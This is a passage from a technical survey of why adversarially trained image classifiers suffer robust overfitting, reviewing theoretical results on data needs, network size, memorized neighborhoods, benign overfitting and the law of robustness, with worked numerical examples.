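Under the standard schedule, almost all the growth in the bound comes before robust test accuracy begins to fall. Wang and colleagues' run of 1,000 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1 would have a bound more than nine times as high as the standard schedule's, but its robust test accuracy stayed level. In Xiao and colleagues' own runs with the standard schedule, robust test accuracy began to fall at the usual time, around epoch 100. To match the theory, however, they used runs at a constant rate of 0.01, which is low enough for robust overfitting without a cut.

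All of this is consistent with the theorems, since they only bound the gap from above. But it means that the number of updates and the size of the kinks can't by themselves explain a decline that starts after the learning rate is cut. Xu and Zhang's time-resolved PAC-Bayesian bound explains the decline better because it tracks how curvature and gradient noise change during training.

A stability bound could do something similar if its constants described the region around the current weights instead of the worst case over all weights. Xiao and colleagues suggest treating M as a local quantity and penalizing it during training. After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, such a bound would grow faster only if the product of G and M increased more than tenfold. Measuring both constants during a normal training run would show whether this happens.

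## What robust generalization requires of data and networks

Stability bounds apply to particular training methods, but other results hold for every method because they concern how much data or how large a network robust classification needs. They show that robustness on new images can require far more data and a far larger network than clean accuracy does, which helps explain the robust generalization gap. They can't by themselves explain why robust test accuracy declines during training, because the best and final checkpoints have the same network size and training set. A few results also describe how the weights change during training, and these come closer to explaining the decline.

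### Data needs in a Gaussian model

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust classification can require many more training examples than clean classification. In their model, two classes are equally common, and an input with label y, which is +1 or −1, consists of d values:

x = y · θ + σ · noise

Here θ is a fixed vector of length √d, the noise is standard normal in every dimension, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). A learner can estimate θ by averaging yᵢxᵢ over n training examples, then classify a new input by the sign of its inner product with this average.

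One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For 99% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε, this learner needs about

n = C · ε² · √d

examples, where C is a constant. The formula applies to budgets between ¼ · d^(−1/4) and ¼, and below that range one example is enough again. Other learning methods can't do much better. When σ is of order d^(1/4) and θ is random, every method has an average robust accuracy of about 50% or less if n is below a constant times ε²√d / ln d.

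Suppose d is one million, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, σ is 20 and ε is 0.25. A classifier learned from one example has about 99.4% clean accuracy and almost 0% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy is still only about 2% with 10 examples, but rises to 83% with 20 and 98% with 25.

After one example, each learned weight is 1 or −1 plus noise with a standard deviation of 20, so the weights are mostly noise. This noise does little harm on an unaltered input because it is unrelated to the noise in the input, and the products of the two mostly cancel over a million values. An attacker who knows the weights can move every input value against the sign of its weight, so the errors add up. More training examples make the weights less noisy, which reduces the error an attacker can cause.

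The amount of data needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input value is 1 or −1 and matches a class pattern slightly more often than not. Again, one example is enough for high clean accuracy, but linear classifiers need many more for robust accuracy. A classifier that first rounds every value to 1 or −1 needs no extra examples, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. MNIST images are almost entirely black or white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the number of training images that networks needed for robustness.

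Scarce data can't be the whole reason for the gap on CIFAR-10. The lower bound applies to any use of the n training examples, including training an image generator on them. Generated images raised a Wide ResNet's robust accuracy by ten points, though the generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set. Ordinary adversarial training had therefore not reached the limit set by those 50,000 images.

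### Network size for old and new images

The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) conclude that a robust model needs both many parameters and a lot of data. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the network size needed for robustness on the training set with the size needed for robustness on new data.

If any two inputs from different classes are at least a distance s apart and the attack budget is below s/4, a ReLU network with about N · d parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can classify N training inputs of dimension d with 100% robust accuracy. Shi, in *Can we avoid robust overfitting in adversarial training?*, gives this distance for CIFAR-10 training images as 0.212 in ℓ∞ norm, almost seven times the usual budget. For CIFAR-10, N · d is 154 million. This parameter count is only an upper limit on what fitting requires,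 and much smaller networks fit almost all the attacked training images in practice.

The network size required for robustness on new data can be exponential in d. Li, Jin and colleagues prove that for some pairs of classes, every ReLU network with fewer than about (1/s)^((d−1)/6) parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. This holds even though a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, and even if the attack budget is a tiny fraction of s.

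The construction is easiest to picture in three dimensions. If s is 0.2, the data are 25 points in a 5-by-5 grid on a horizontal sheet, each shifted very slightly up or down at random. Points above the sheet belong to one class and points below it to the other. Without an attack, a classifier only has to check the height. But an attacker can push any point through the sheet, which makes the height useless, so a robust classifier has to store the label of each grid position.

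In d dimensions, there are 5^(d−1) positions with arbitrary labels. The number of arbitrary labels a network can store grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so the number of parameters it needs grows exponentially with d. With 3,072 input values, it needs more than 10³⁵⁷.

Real images are unlikely to have such arbitrary labels. In the construction, the labels of the training points also carry no information about the other positions, so even a network of unlimited size couldn't learn to be robust from a realistic training set. Li, Jin and colleagues conjecture that the low robust test accuracy seen in practice comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than from training algorithms. The gains from generated images on CIFAR-10 are evidence against this, because they didn't require a change in network size.

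*Low intrinsic dimension.* Images may occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. An MNIST image has 784 pixel values, but about ten numbers can describe it reasonably well. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, Li, Jin and colleagues prove that a network of size exponential in roughly k, instead of the input dimension d, is enough for perfect robust accuracy. Their proof covers only attacks that stay on the surface, but PGD can move an image off it.

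They also prove that some data on such surfaces require a size of at least about

(s · √(d/k))^(−k/2)

This lower bound grows exponentially with k only when s is less than √(k/d). For MNIST, √(k/d) is about 0.11, while Shi gives the distance between classes as 0.737. The bound therefore doesn't imply that MNIST needs a large network.

*Larger budgets.* Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, studied how the cost of fitting a training set robustly grows with the attack. Let ρ be the ℓ2 budget divided by half the smallest distance between differently labeled training inputs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, these numbers of parameters are enough:

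| Range of ρ | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/(5N√d) | √N |
| From there to 1/(5√d) | N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2) |
| From there to 1 | N · d² · ρ⁴ |

In the first range, robustness requires no extra parameters, since fitting the same inputs without an attack also takes about √N. But for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this range ends at a ρ of about 0.00000007. In the last range, doubling the budget multiplies the bound by 16. Kim and colleagues also prove that some datasets require more parameters as ρ grows. This agrees with the suggestion that robust overfitting weakens at very large budgets because networks can no longer fit their hard training images.

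### A clean classifier with memorized neighborhoods

Adversarially trained networks can overfit on attacked images and still classify most new images correctly when nobody attacks them. Li and Li (2023), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ask how a network can have high clean test accuracy and high robust training accuracy but low robust test accuracy. They use "robust overfitting" to mean the gap between robust training and robust test accuracy, not a decline in robust test accuracy during training.

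They construct such a classifier from an ordinary one, g, which is accurate on clean inputs but easy to attack:

f(x) = yᵢ if x is within ε of a training input xᵢ, and f(x) = g(x) otherwise

This classifier has 100% robust training accuracy, because every permitted change to a training input stays inside its memorized neighborhood. The neighborhoods of different classes don't overlap if the classes are more than 2ε apart. A new input usually lies outside all the neighborhoods, so g classifies it correctly, but an attack on g succeeds.

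If the size of g is polynomial in d, the neighborhoods add only about N · d parameters, while a classifier that is robust on new data may need exponentially many. Li and Li suggest that this difference may lead adversarial training toward the solution with fewer parameters. The size bounds alone don't prove this, and real networks clearly don't get all their robustness from such neighborhoods, since they remain considerably robust on new images even after the decline.

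The same construction can also be harmless. Shi reports a proof, from joint work with Liu, Cao and Suykens, that uses memorized neighborhoods around training inputs but a better classifier everywhere else. The neighborhoods add at most about n · (4ε)^d to the robust error, where n is the number of training inputs. This bound is roughly the total volume of the regions from which an attacker can reach a neighborhood, and it is practically zero when inputs have thousands of dimensions.

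The proof assumes that the inputs are spread out in pixel space, the budget is small and the true label probabilities vary smoothly. The network's size depends heavily on this smoothness. If every label probability is at least 0.1 away from 50%, the main term in the size is 10^(d/a), where a measures smoothness. This is exponential in d unless a grows with d. The result shows that good robust classifiers can fit the training set perfectly, but not that adversarial training finds them.

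### How training could reach this solution

Li and Li also analyze training itself, in a model where each input consists of several patches. One patch contains the signal, a vector of length α that points one way for one class and the opposite way for the other. The other patches contain only Gaussian noise. The attack can change only the signal patch, and its budget is almost as large as the signal:

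ε = α · (1 − 1/(√d · log factors))

If a patch has 10,000 values, the attack can erase 99% of the signal, ignoring log factors. The network has two layers and raises each unit's response to a power of at least 3, so a signal at 1% of its original strength produces at most a millionth of the original response. The loss combines clean and attacked images.

Training goes through three phases:

1. The network learns the signal well enough to classify clean inputs.
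2. It almost stops learning the signal, because the attacked inputs contain so little of it.
3. It fits the attacked training inputs by memorizing the noise in their other patches.

By the end of training, clean test accuracy and robust training accuracy are close to 100%, but robust test accuracy is at most about 50%. The memorized noise doesn't help on new inputs because their noise is different. As in Lee and Chung's model, the training attack can't alter the noise, and this probably makes the noise easier to memorize.

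A simulation with 20 training examples showed the three phases and ended with 98.5% clean test accuracy, 100% robust training accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy under PGD. But the signal length and the attack budget were both 10, so the attack could erase the signal and make the two classes identical. No classifier could have exceeded 50% robust test accuracy under those conditions, so the simulation supports the order of the phases but not the claim that training misses an available robust solution.

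Li and Li also trained real networks of different sizes with PGD. The robust training accuracy of a 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 rose from 64.2% at the standard width to 97.4% at five times that width and 99.6% at ten times. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, small networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. Both results fit the idea that memorizing neighborhoods takes extra capacity.

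Of the results on what robustness requires, this one comes closest to explaining a decline in robust test accuracy during training, because the network learns useful features first and memorizes noise later. But the theorem gives that accuracy only at the end of training, so it doesn't show whether accuracy was higher after the first phase. Repeating the simulation with a budget of 9 and measuring robust test accuracy after each phase would be a simple way to check.

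### When overfitting does no harm

Benign overfitting occurs when a classifier fits noisy training data perfectly but still does almost as well as possible on new data. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) proved that this can happen under adversarial attack in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. In their model, an input is yμ plus random noise, where the vector μ is the signal, and at most a fraction β of the labels are wrong. They train a two-layer network by gradient descent against the exact worst-case ℓ2 attack.

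The network fits every training label under attack, including the wrong ones. With high probability, its robust error on new data is at most

β + 2 · exp(−c · ‖μ‖² · (‖μ‖ · √(n/d) / C − ε/‖μ‖)²)

where c and C are constants. The bound applies only if ε/‖μ‖ is no larger than the term before it in the inner bracket. Since a share β of the test labels may also be wrong, an error close to β is about the best possible.

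The term ‖μ‖ · √(n/d) measures how well the network can learn the direction of the signal. Suppose a linear classifier averages 100 examples, each made up of 250,000 values that combine a signal of length 5 with standard normal noise. Summed over the examples, the signal has length 500 and the noise about 5,000, so the cosine between the learned direction and the true one is about 0.1. An attack larger than a tenth of the signal's length would defeat this classifier on most inputs. As in Schmidt and colleagues' model, more examples would improve the learned direction and let the classifier withstand a stronger attack.

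Memorized wrong labels do little harm here because the theorem requires d to be larger than n², and random inputs in so many dimensions are much further from one another than the attacker can move them. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem on the harm from wrong labels instead assumes enough training examples to put a mislabeled one within the attacker's reach of almost any input.

CIFAR-10 is far from meeting the theorem's condition. Its 50,000 training images would each need more than 2.5 billion values instead of 3,072. The condition may be stricter than necessary, though. In a simulation with 100 examples, 1,000 dimensions, 10% wrong labels and attacks of 5% to 15% of the signal, the robust training loss went to zero and robust test accuracy approached 90% under PGD.

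Wang, Zhang and Arora see no conflict between their guarantee and robust overfitting, because the guarantee requires a small attack, and experiments, including those of Wei and colleagues, find little robust overfitting when the attack is small. But the theorem doesn't describe the kind of training in which robust overfitting appears. Its network classifies every training example correctly after the first update, so training has no late period in which the network starts to fit hard examples.

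*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* proves a similar result for a simplified transformer. Again, each input has one signal patch and several noise patches, and the dimension is much larger than the square of the number of examples. All the labels are correct, so a perfect classifier exists. This makes the result weaker than benign overfitting in the usual sense, which requires noise that no classifier can predict.

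Let SNR be the signal length divided by the typical length of a noise patch. The outcome depends on N · SNR², where N is the number of training examples, and on the attack budget:

- With a small budget, the attention mechanism learns to focus on the signal. N · SNR² only has to exceed a constant.
- With a moderate budget, the attack keeps attention spread evenly over all patches, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. It trains more slowly by a factor equal to the number of patches, and N · SNR² must be larger.
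- With a budget at least as large as the signal, every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

In the first two cases, the bound on robust error is exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − ε/‖μ‖)²), where ε is the attack size and ‖μ‖ is the signal length. An attack half as large as the signal reduces the exponent to a quarter of its value without an attack.

The bound can't hold all the way up to ε = ‖μ‖. The signals of the two classes are perpendicular, so their midpoint is about 0.71‖μ‖ from each. An attacker with that budget can make the classes identical, which limits any classifier to 50% robust accuracy. The moderate range must therefore end below 0.71‖μ‖.

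| Result | Network | Wrong labels | Attack budget | Robust accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and Arora | Two layers | Up to a share β | Small fraction of the signal | Near 1 − β |
| *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* | Simplified transformer | None | Less than 0.71 of the signal | Near 100% |
| Li and Li | Two-layer convolutional | None | Almost the whole signal | At most about 50% |

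The harmful and harmless cases differ most obviously in the attack's size relative to the signal. They also use different networks, which may matter as much. Li and Li chose a nonlinear network partly because earlier work had proved that linear models can remain robust on new data after adversarial training. Real images have no single signal whose length we could measure, so it is unclear where CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would fall in this table.

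### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness (2021) concerns how smoothly a network can fit noisy data. If a network with p parameters fits N examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

√(N · d / p)

up to logarithmic factors. A network therefore needs about N · d parameters to fit such data smoothly. For CIFAR-10 the formula gives about 3.7 for a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters and 2.1 for a WRN-28-10 with 36 million, if we ignore the constants. This is consistent with wider networks being more robust. But the law concerns the training data and the steepest slope anywhere, so it doesn't directly limit robust test accuracy.

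Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust generalization as an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* takes a step toward solving it. For squared loss, the paper starts from a simple bound. An attack of size ε can change the output of a network with Lipschitz constant L by at most Lε. If r is the network's average clean training loss, its robust training loss is therefore at most (√r + Lε)². Its expected test loss can't be lower than the noise in the labels, v, so:

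robust generalization gap ≥ v − (√r + Lε)²

Suppose v is 0.25, r is 0.01 and ε is 0.1. With L = 1, the gap in loss is at least 0.21. With L = 4, the bound is zero, so it doesn't guarantee a gap. Smoothness alone therefore doesn't close the gap. A smooth network that fits noisy labels is robust on its training examples, but it can't predict the label noise in new examples.

The paper then combines this bound with limits on how well Lipschitz functions can fit random noise. Over all such functions, the Lipschitz constant needed to fit n noisy examples is at least of order n^(1/d), which was already known from an earlier extension of the law. This order doesn't depend on the attack budget, but the lower limit for functions with a small robust loss does.

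These last results are almost uninformative for images. With 50,000 examples and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, and it would barely change with a million times as many examples. The limit for functions with a small robust loss requires n^(−1/d) to be small, but here it is 0.996. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 10³⁰⁷² images. The simple bound on the gap doesn't have this problem, but it applies to squared loss, and networks are usually trained with cross-entropy. The paper includes no experiments.
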